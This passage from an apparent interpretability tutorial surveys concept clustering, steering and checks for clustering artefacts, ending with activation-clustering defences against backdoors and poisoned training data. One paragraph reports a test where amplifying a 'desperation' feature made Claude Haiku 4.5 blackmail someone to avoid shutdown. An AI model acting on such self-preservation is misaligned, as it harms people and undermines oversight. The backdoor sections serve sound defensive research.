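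TCAV can test only concepts that someone has proposed. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) uses clustering to find candidate concepts. Its method, ACE, cuts 50 images of a class into segments at three levels of detail, from small patches of texture to whole objects. It enlarges each segment to the size of a full image, runs it through the network, and clusters the activations with k-means. It then discards segments far from their centroid and calculates a TCAV score for each cluster.

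Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes in the image network Inception-V3. The clusters were easy to recognise. Shown six segments, one of them from a different cluster, 30 people found the odd one out 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. For police vans, the important clusters included tyres and the police logo, but asphalt was unimportant although it appeared in almost every picture. For basketball, the players' jerseys were the most important cluster, ahead of the ball. A jersey appeared in 48 of the 50 basketball training images that Ghorbani and colleagues checked.

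They then tested the clusters on 1,000 new images by adding and deleting segments. When the network was given only the segments from the five most important clusters, its accuracy reached roughly 80% of its original level. Deleting those segments from complete images made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. For comparison, they also added and deleted clusters in random order and from least to most important.

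These tests change the picture rather than the activation, so they do not depend on choosing a direction. The problem with deletion is that an image with missing pieces is unlike the training images, and larger pieces leave larger holes. The addition test is more convincing. Ghorbani and colleagues also scattered segments from the four most important clusters at random over a blank image. The network identified more than 80% of these collages correctly in 20 classes, and over 40% in more than half of the classes, although there are 1,000 possible answers. It recognized basketball from the jerseys, without a ball or a court. The collages are also unlike the training images, but that alone would not lead the network to the right class so often.

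### Subtracting a cluster's average from a language model

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* presents LACOAT, a method for explaining a single prediction by a language model. It first clusters the activations of words in the training texts. For a new text, it uses gradients to find the words that contributed most to the prediction, then assigns each word's activation to a cluster. A language model then describes what the text has in common with the cluster.

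In one example, a model wrongly classified a negative film review as positive, and the cluster given as the explanation contained reviews that mixed praise with criticism. Replacing "laughing" with "kidding" corrected the prediction, and the explanation changed to a cluster of negative opinions. The cluster and the prediction changed together, but this does not show that one caused the other.

The direct test subtracts the average of the most important cluster from the last-layer activation that feeds the classifier. (VQLC's later removal test used projection instead.) The control subtracts a random vector of the same length. The results for RoBERTa were:

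| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after subtracting the cluster | Labels changed by the cluster | Labels changed by a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.14% |
| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.13% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.55% |

Subtracting a cluster's average changes far more labels than subtracting a random vector, but part of this difference may come from the method of subtraction. For film reviews, the most important token in the last layer is the classification token, so the test subtracts from its activation the average of the cluster it belongs to, which leaves a vector close to zero. A classifier that receives nearly the same vector for every review will tend to give every review the same label. If half of the reviews are positive, this alone would change about half of the labels,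 which is close to the observed 44%. Subtracting the average of all activations would show how much of the effect is specific to the cluster.

The sentence-pair task has three possible labels, so the same mechanism should have changed about two-thirds of the predictions, but only 8.8% changed. The paper suggests that the relevant information in this task is spread over several clusters. That is plausible, and removing several clusters together would test it.

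### Reasoning categories that steer a model

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which used clusters to build a working model out of parts of two others. The experiment compared nine reasoning models, which are language models trained to reason at length, with the base models they came from. Four of the reasoning models learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful answers. Four learned by distillation, imitating reasoning written by a stronger model. The ninth, QwQ-32B, learned by both methods.

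They began with about 430,000 sentences from reasoning written in response to 12,102 exam questions in many subjects. They averaged the activations within each sentence and trained small SAEs on the averages. Each SAE had between 5 and 50 features, and at most three could be active for any one sentence. An SAE this small works much like a clustering method in which a sentence can belong to up to three groups.

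A language model named each category after reading 100 of the sentences that activated it most and 100 random ones. Examples from the smallest reasoning model include "Arithmetic Computation", "Answer Declarations" and "Action Step Specification". Other language models then scored each set of categories in three ways:

- Consistency was the F1 score of a judge who used a category's description to tell its sentences from others.
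- Completeness was the average rating, from 0 to 10, of how well sentences fitted their assigned category. A missing category should lower this, because some sentences would have nowhere suitable to go.
- Independence was the share of pairs of categories that a judge rated as less than half similar.

The average of the three rose with the number of categories until there were around 10 to 20, then levelled off. Venhoff and colleagues chose between 5 and 15 for each model. To check the names, one person named the 15 categories of a 7-billion-parameter model without seeing the machine's labels. Eight names matched exactly, six partly, and one not at all.

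They also retrained that model's SAE from five different starting points. On average, 93% of the features in one run had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs. But they report elsewhere that the directions within a single SAE usually had similarities close to 1 with one another. If that was true of this SAE, two features with different meanings could easily have passed the threshold.

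#### From categories to directions with an effect

An SAE is trained to find directions that account for variation among the activations, and these may not be the directions that influence the output. Suppose the first number in an activation varies between −10 and 10 with a sentence's length, the second varies between −1 and 1 with whether the model is checking its work, and only the second affects the next word. An SAE with one feature would represent the first number, because ignoring it would cause much larger errors. Adding that feature to an activation would not change the next word.

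For this reason, Venhoff and colleagues kept the categories but learned new directions for steering. They had the base model read text written by the reasoning model and found the positions where the base model would have chosen a different next word. The SAE assigned each of these positions to a category. They then trained one vector per category so that adding it to the base model's activation made the reasoning model's word more likely. A small additional network set the vector's strength at each position.

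#### The hybrid model

The vectors allowed them to build a hybrid of the two models, which works as follows.

1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
2. If they disagree, the SAE finds the strongest category in the reasoning model's activation.
3. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activation, and the base model chooses the token.

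They measured how much of the difference in accuracy the hybrid recovered:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level math problems, one 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, its reasoning model 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap between the other two. The table gives the recovery in per cent for all nine pairs. MATH500 and Hendrycks-MATH have harder problems than GSM8K.

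| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement | 83 | 95 | 107 |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement | 71 | 83 | 88 |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement | 88 | 50 | 49 |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement | 94 | 60 | 49 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −3 | 6 | −9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3 | 1 | −6 |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 22 | 18 | 15 |
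| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 32 | 15 | 13 |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29 | 14 | 16 |

The average for reinforcement learning is 76%. Venhoff and colleagues give an average of 11% for distillation, which matches the table only if QwQ-32B is included in that average. The four purely distilled models average about 8%.

They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps its base model could already perform, while distillation teaches new steps. The 32-billion-parameter models provide the best support for this. ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-32B share a base model and reach similar accuracy, so the gaps to recover are almost the same size, yet the hybrid recovered far more of the gap for ORZ-32B. The smaller pairs are harder to compare. For example, the two 1.5-billion-parameter models came from different base models.

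The researchers tested which parts of the hybrid mattered by replacing them one at a time in two of the reinforcement-learning pairs. The complete hybrids recovered about 77% on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing a random category at each step reduced this to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the learned vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions made the smaller hybrid worse than its base model, while the larger one still recovered 28%.

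The drop with random categories is good evidence that the categories separate positions where the base model needs different kinds of help. It does not show that the names describe that help correctly, because the vectors were trained only to reproduce the reasoning model's words. A vector for "Arithmetic Computation" might work just by making digits more likely. The experiment also did not include simpler groupings. Training a single vector for all positions, or one for each type of upcoming word, would show how much the reasoning categories add.

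The conclusion about training also has limits. The hybrid still runs the full reasoning model at every step to decide where and how to steer. In the reinforcement-learning pairs it changes only about 5% to 12% of tokens, but these are the places where the two models disagree, so even a few changes may provide a lot of information. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could reflect a failure to find the right vectors. Another way of training the vectors might find steps in the base model that this one missed. The tests cover only mathematics.

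### Predicting which features will have an effect

Interventions take time, so it would help to know in advance which clusters or features are worth testing. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a May 2026 report from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner show that the usual descriptions of features are a poor guide. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that seemed to represent green. Both were active on the same token, had similar examples and directly promoted words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

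The researchers found that the two features promote or suppress different later features. The feature that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to features for writing colours as numeric codes on web pages. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green, suppressing this second feature made it give the code for blue instead. A test on the grass question alone would have wrongly suggested that the model never uses the second feature.

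One test used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the output for a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to have that effect. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
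| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The model did little better than guessing when it had only the texts. Connections helped, but even the best score was far from 0. Ten groups are also a small sample, and the researchers had chosen features that looked alike, so texts may be more informative in ordinary cases. They expect the approach to work for any vector in the residual stream, which would include a cluster's centroid.

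They also applied it to a scenario in which an AI assistant can avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Several features seemed to concern desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature, but not the others, led the model to blackmail.

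This dependence on the prompt appears to be common. Hoang and colleagues removed individual SAE features in many contexts and compared how the scores of all possible next words changed. They had enough data on 10,632 features related to facts about cities, and only 25 of these pushed the scores in one consistent direction. Features for operations such as copying varied even more, which makes sense, because copying "apple" and copying "car" require different outputs. A researcher testing a cluster should therefore look at the effect on each input as well as the average. If removing a cluster's direction raises the probability of an answer by 0.3 for half of the inputs and lowers it by 0.3 for the rest, the average effect is zero, even though the network uses the direction for every input.

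## Telling real structure from artefacts

k-means returns K clusters from any data with at least K different points, including pure noise. Interventions don't rule this out. If a researcher cuts a continuous range of activations in half and moves one across the cut, the output may well change, even though the cut is arbitrary. To find out whether the groups themselves are real, researchers need to vary the things that shouldn't matter and compare the results with data that contain no groups.

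### Clustering again

The easiest check is to repeat the clustering with new random seeds, which change the starting centroids, and with new samples of activations. Researchers usually compare two runs with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how often the runs agree on whether a pair of activations belongs in the same cluster, corrected for chance. The table shows two runs on the same 12 activations.

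| | Second run, cluster P | Cluster Q | Cluster R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, cluster A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Cluster B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Cluster C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

A group of m activations contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Let S be the number of pairs that share a cluster in both runs, A the number that share one in the first run, B the number that share one in the second, and N the number of all pairs. Then

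ARI = (S − E) / (½(A + B) − E), with E = A × B / N

E is the expected value of S if the second run had assigned the activations to clusters at random while keeping its cluster sizes. Here S is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12, A and B are both 18, and N is 66, so E is 4.91 and the ARI is 7.09/13.09, or 0.54. The unadjusted Rand index is 0.82.

Identical clusterings score 1, and unrelated ones score 0 on average. If the runs used different samples, the researcher can assign each activation in a common set to its nearest centroid in each run and compare the assignments. A clustering passes if nearly all pairs of runs score close to 1, and fails if the scores are low or vary widely. There is no agreed threshold, and the average can hide differences between clusters. In the table, cluster A is identical in both runs, but B and C have exchanged a member, so it's worth checking each cluster separately before naming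 it.

Passing this test doesn't show that the clusters are real. If points evenly fill a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, k-means with K = 2 cuts it across the middle almost every time. The ARI between runs is then close to 1, even though there are no groups. If the points fill a square, a vertical and a horizontal cut are equally good, and two runs that cut in different directions have an ARI of about 0.

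### Seeds and sparse autoencoders

SAEs often learn different features when they are retrained with a different random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another to maximise average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this measure, 30% of features were shared between SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

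Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these features looked meaningful. One represented abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 when a judge used it to detect the feature. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A feature can therefore have a good label and still not reappear in another SAE.

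Smaller dictionaries shared more features. This fits the 93% match that Venhoff and colleagues reported for their dictionary of 15 reasoning categories, although that figure may be too high.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the features that don't reappear from one training run to the next. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature had a close match in the other 95. The average was about 75%, but most features recurred either in almost every run or in almost none.

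Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for the unstable features' weaker and less frequent activity. The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

Although the individual features changed from run to run, the space they spanned stayed largely the same. For example, suppose one SAE finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none match. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, and either can describe any activation in it.

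Clusters can fail in a similar way when activations vary continuously across a region, because each run may divide the region in a different place. Merging B and C in the table gives the same cluster of eight in both runs. A low ARI is therefore a reason to try a smaller K before rejecting the clusters.

### Shuffled activations

The stability of the clusters should be compared with the stability obtained on data without structure. One way to create such data is to shuffle each column of the activation table separately. Each coordinate keeps its values, including any extreme ones in dominant dimensions, but the combinations of values become random.

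For the six-point example from earlier, the best two clusters have an SSE of 10.67. One shuffle of the coordinates gives the points (0,8), (0,0), (2,10), (8,2), (8,8) and (10,0), whose best two clusters have an SSE of 96. The total spread is still 202.67, so the low SSE of the original points comes from how their coordinates are paired. On real activations, a researcher would repeat the shuffle perhaps 100 times. The clusters pass if their SSE is well below those of the shuffled versions, and fail if it falls among them.

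This test is easy to pass, because even a single long cloud of points at 45 degrees to the axes will have a much lower SSE than its shuffled version, since its coordinates are correlated. A harder test compares the activations with random points from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution that has the same averages and correlations. If the activations don't form tighter clusters than these points, k-means may have only cut up one elongated cloud.

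### Networks with random weights

The best way to test whether the groups come from training is to compare the trained network with the same network given random weights, using the same inputs. Shuffled activations can't show this. When Rauber and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks, they found that an untrained layer already grouped most handwritten digits correctly.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the weights of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replacing all the weights in some versions and keeping the trained token embeddings in others. They trained SAEs on each version, had a language model describe 100 features per SAE, and tested whether a judge could use the descriptions to identify the tokens that activated each feature.

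Random and trained networks had similar scores in many settings, and in the largest model their scores overlapped across the layers. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each token's embedding in the trained network with fresh noise, so that the same word had a different vector each time it occurred.

An SAE can find a feature for "tax" in a random network that has learned nothing about tax. This may be because the network still receives the same vector every time the word occurs, and its layers preserve much of that regularity. k-means could find a cluster for "tax" there for the same reason.

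Heap and colleagues say their result reveals a weakness in the scores and doesn't show that SAEs on trained networks find nothing the networks learned. They cite two experiments in which random networks did worse. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that description scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, aren't necessarily rare or tied to particular inputs.

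A different measurement did separate the networks. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activity across tokens:

H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The same calculation works for clusters. Clusters pass if those from the trained network bring together different words in ways that those from the random network don't. If both networks mostly produce one cluster per word, training probably isn't responsible for the clusters.

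Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the network. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In a third, the encoder stayed random. On Gemma-2-2B, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal SAEs.

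This is a serious problem for the scores, but calling the version whose directions could move "random" is too strong. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so such a feature could have learned a great deal.

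Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types of sparse autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right features. For k-means, a comparable baseline would use K randomly chosen activations as fixed centroids. If the resulting clusters get labels as good as those for the k-means clusters, good labels are weak evidence that k-means found the right groups.

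### Changing the corpus

A pattern can be stable and come from training, but hold only for one kind of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in BERT's last layer, number 221, that seemed easy to interpret. In questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described events and began with dates. In novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

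To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed two annotators sets of ten sentences, each set drawn from one of four collections, without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. The table shows the share of sets in which both annotators found a pattern.

| Sentences | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
| Most active for a neuron | 80% |
| Most active for a random direction | 82% |
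| Chosen at random | 14% |

Random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

This happens for two reasons. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences farthest along any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. The four collections of sentences occupy mostly separate regions of the activation space, so the farthest sentences in each come from different neighbourhoods. An annotator who reads only one collection sees a consistent pattern and has no reason to doubt it.

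Clustering avoids part of this problem because it groups nearby activations and doesn't assume that a concept continues along a direction. But a cluster's name can still depend on the corpus. If a researcher mixes several collections, the clusters may mainly separate the collections, which would be easy to mistake for a distinction between topics.

A researcher can test cluster names by choosing them using one corpus, then assigning activations from a different corpus to the nearest centroids. A name passes if it fits the new members about as well as the old ones, so "questions about songs" would fail if that cluster filled up with dates. The researcher should also compare distances to the centroid, because if the new members are much farther away than the original ones, the new corpus may contain nothing that belongs in that cluster.

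### Changing the words

Concepts usually come with typical words, so a cluster that seems to represent a concept may depend only on those words. For example, text in which a model reasons step by step often contains "wait", "but" and "let's". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (January 2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues tested whether SAE features that seem to track reasoning respond only to such words.

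They used 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. In each, they selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's favourite words into the ordinary text and measured the effect as

d = (average activity with the words − average activity without them) / standard deviation

If the average rises from 2 to 5 and the standard deviation is 3, d is 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

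Between 45% and 90% of the features showed at least a small effect, and in the three main models, 23% to 66% showed a large one. These figures somewhat overstate the case for the word explanation, because Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest result for each feature.

They tested 248 of the remaining features with Gemini 3 Pro, a language model. For each feature, it wrote passages that contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the feature. It also paraphrased reasoning passages to keep their meaning while making the feature inactive. It had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples of both kinds, and it classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features.

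The first experiment is strong evidence against naming a feature from a comparison of two kinds of text. The second is harder to interpret, because a determined search may find counterexamples even for a feature that is right 95% of the time. Ma and colleagues don't report trying the procedure on a feature whose meaning is undisputed, so it's hard to know whether any feature could pass. They also point out that a model could represent reasoning across many features at once, which this test would miss.

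Both experiments are easy to adapt to clusters, including Venhoff and colleagues' reasoning categories. For a cluster called "checking earlier work", a researcher could insert "wait" into a recipe and rewrite some of the cluster's sentences without that word. The name passes the test if the recipe stays out of the cluster and the rewritten sentences stay in. If the recipe joins the cluster and the rewritten sentences drop out, "sentences with *wait*" would be a better name.

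### Groups that exist only in the picture

Researchers often judge clusters from a two-dimensional map of the activations, usually made with t-SNE or UMAP. t-SNE converts the distances around each point into probabilities that other points are its neighbours. It then moves the points on the map until the distances there give similar probabilities. Its perplexity setting controls roughly how many neighbours influence each point.

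*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change which maps t-SNE can produce. Suppose points are a distance of 1 apart within each of two groups and 2 apart between them, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. The silhouette score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 104, and the distances about 10.05 and 10.20. The silhouette score falls to about 0.015 because the groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE can still produce exactly the same map of two distinct clusters.

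Maps can hide groups as well as exaggerate them. Bergam and colleagues made a t-SNE map of 2,225 BBC news articles, using vectors from the language model RoBERTa. When they added 220 specially placed points, the silhouette score of the five news topics on the map, which measures how well separated they are, fell by as much as half. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not disturb the topics, because t-SNE drew the outliers close to the other points. Someone looking for unusual inputs on such a map could easily miss them. In preliminary tests, UMAP had similar problems, although a single added point did less damage than with t-SNE.

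*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) shows both kinds of false grouping in one simple example. The researchers drew 500 points from two overlapping clouds. With a perplexity of 50, t-SNE pushed the points in the overlap towards one side or the other, which made the clouds look more distinct than they were. With a perplexity of 5, it broke the clouds into many small pieces. In activations from an image network, t-SNE likewise placed photographs that were ambiguous to the network inside well-separated groups.

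Biologists have argued about how useful these maps are. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on the map. The average Jaccard distance, the share of all the neighbours in the two lists that appear in only one of them, was above 0.7. A distance of 0.7 means that the lists share about 14 of their 30 cells. In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied that these measures were too limited. They agreed that the maps don't preserve distances, but found that they can still provide useful information about neighbourhoods and cell types.

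Both positions lead to much the same practice. It is safer to cluster the original activations and use the map only to display the result. A group visible on the map can be accepted as real if it also has a good silhouette score in the original space and persists when the perplexity and seed change. If it appears at only one setting, it is probably an artefact of the map.

### Why no algorithm removes the need to choose

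A better clustering algorithm would not remove the need for these checks. Jon Kleinberg proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002) that no rule for dividing points into clusters based on the distances between them can meet three modest conditions at once.

- Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same number doesn't change the clusters. Measuring in inches instead of centimetres should make no difference.
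- Richness: every possible division of the points is the result for some set of distances.
- Consistency: moving points closer together within clusters, and farther apart between them, doesn't change the clusters.

No clustering rule can satisfy richness, scale invariance and consistency together. By richness, the rule puts every point in its own cluster for some set of distances, D, and puts all the points in one cluster for another set, D′. Suppose D′ is multiplied by a number large enough to make every distance in it greater than the corresponding distance in D. By scale invariance, the rule must still return a single cluster. But compared with D, the scaled distances only move points in different clusters farther apart, so by consistency the rule must also put every point in its own cluster, which is impossible if there are two or more points.

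Every algorithm therefore violates at least one condition. k-means violates richness because it always returns K clusters, and it can violate consistency too. Hierarchical clustering with a fixed distance threshold violates scale invariance, so doubling all the activations can change the clusters even though the activations' relative distances stay the same.

The theorem rules out a clustering method that behaves well on all data without any decisions from the researcher. The researcher therefore has to choose something, such as K, a distance or a minimum size, and should report whether the conclusions hold under a different choice. Clusters can still be real. If a layer's activations form three tight groups far apart, almost any sensible method will find them.

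### Agreement between different methods

Methods with different assumptions are unlikely to make all the same mistakes, so agreement between them is good evidence. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, provide an example with clusters that don't use activations at all. They started from the small language model Pythia-14M and sampled many slightly altered versions of its weights. For each token in its context, they measured how the model's error on that token varied together with a measurement φ tied to one attention head:

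χ = −Cov(φ, error on this token − average error)

Doing this for every head gives each token a list of numbers, called susceptibilities. The model probably predicts tokens with similar lists in similar ways.

Gordon and colleagues linked each of 780,000 tokens to its nearest neighbours and looked for groups with low conductance, the share of a group's links that lead outside it. They found 510 clusters. The asterisk in "3\*4" fell into a different cluster from the asterisk that marks italics. Several letters used as variables after a multiplication sign fell into the same cluster.

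They then compared the clusters with SAE features from a larger model, Pythia-70M. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on that cluster's tokens but not on tokens from other randomly chosen clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. They warn against reading too much into this figure, since a token can activate several features but belongs to only one cluster.

The researchers also compared the clusters with random sets of tokens. When they recalculated the links using larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the clusters still had conductances well below 1, while the random sets had conductances of about 1.

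However, all these models learned from the same text, and many clusters consist of a single token in a particular role. Two methods could agree on such clusters because both are sensitive to which token is present. A useful control would group tokens by spelling alone and count how many groups match an SAE feature. If about half did, the 50.8% would not be evidence that the two methods had found the same learned structure.

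## Finding poisoned training data and hidden subgroups

Poisoned training data is one of the few cases where researchers can check clusters against known correct answers. When they plant the poison themselves, they know which examples they altered and can count how many a clustering method finds.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a network through its training data. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small sticker, to some examples and labels them with the output they want. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, give the example of stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit". A network trained on data that includes these examples classifies ordinary signs correctly, so it passes the usual tests. But anyone who puts the sticker on a real stop sign can make the network classify it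 as a speed limit.

### Splitting each class in two

Chen and colleagues gave the name "activation clustering" to a specific procedure for finding poisoned training examples. It relies on the network giving poisoned and clean examples the same label for different reasons. The network labels a real speed-limit sign correctly from the features of a speed-limit sign, but it gives a poisoned stop sign that same label because it detects the sticker together with the features of a stop sign.

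1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run the same data through it and save the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Separate the activations by label.
4. Reduce each activation to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. (PCA worked less well.)
5. Run k-means with K = 2 on each label's activations.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

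The last step is necessary because k-means also splits clean classes in two. One check is to compare the sizes of the clusters, since clean classes tend to split more evenly. A second is the silhouette score, which should be higher if there are two distinct groups. A third is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and then have it classify that cluster. The score for this check is the number of examples that the new network gives their original label, divided by the number that it gives the most common other label. A score below 1 suggests poison. For example, if the new network classifies 95 of 100 examples labeled as speed limits as stop signs and 2 as speed limits, the score is 2/95, or about 0.02.

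| Test | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Retraining score | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 316 |

Only retraining leaves a wide gap between poisoned and clean classes, but it requires another training run.

On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the two clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave 58.6%, so most of the separation came from the network. With 33% poisoned, raw pixels reached 90.8%, and the activations added much less. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and also on film reviews. The attack on the reviews added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive ones and labelled them negative. To repair a digit classifier, Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned images their correct labels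 and continued training, which reduced error rates from between 31% and 35% to below 2%.

### Poison that is rare, common or hard to see

k-means can miss poison when there is very little of it. Suppose 1,000 activations have the label "speed limit". The clean ones form two equal groups 3 apart, for bright and dark photographs, and the poisoned ones lie 10 away from the centre of the clean ones in an unrelated direction. With 100 poisoned examples, separating them reduces the SSE by 9,000, while separating bright from dark reduces it by about 2,700, so k-means finds the poison. With only 10, the reductions are 990 and about 2,200. k-means then splits the photographs by brightness and leaves the poison in one of the halves.

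Too much poison causes a different problem. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, used a detector that flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of its class. It caught more than 99% of the poison in chest X-rays. The results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, were less consistent:

| Share of all training data poisoned | Share of the target class poisoned | Poison caught |
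|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 0% |

At the highest rate, the backdoor worked on 97% of images with the trigger, yet the detector flagged nothing. The 35% size limit is the obvious explanation, although Tamang did not check how k-means had divided the class. A second detector, which has no such limit, also fell to near chance. It scores examples by how far they lie from the class average along the main direction of variation. Tamang does not explain its failure, but if poisoned and clean images formed two distinct groups of equal size, the average would be halfway between them and both would get similar scores. So k-means may well have separated the groups correctly, and only the size limit stopped the first detector from flagging the poisoned images.

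Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested activation clustering on spoken commands in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks*. Poison outnumbered clean examples in the target class by about three to two, and activation clustering removed 4% of the poison and 24% of the clean data. They suggest that the trigger, a quiet clap laid over the recording, was also harder to detect than a patch on an image. Their own method trains a separate network without labels, groups all the recordings together into 1,000 clusters, and discards any recording whose label is in the minority in its cluster. After a second round of clustering, it had removed 99.7% of the poison and 5.5% of the clean data.

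Poisoned data can also resemble clean data, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks* describes for CIFAR-10 images whose trigger is a single pixel. In a clean-label attack, the attacker makes small changes to photographs of dogs, for example, and keeps the label "dog". Chen and colleagues thought their clusters separated so well because the poisoned images had obvious features of another class, which clean-label images lack. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of such poison. They add that methods without confirmed examples, including activation clustering, tend to discard a lot of clean data. SAGE instead compares each image with a small set that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. Against clean-label attacks without a trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and discarded less than 2% of the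 training data.

### Backdoors in language models

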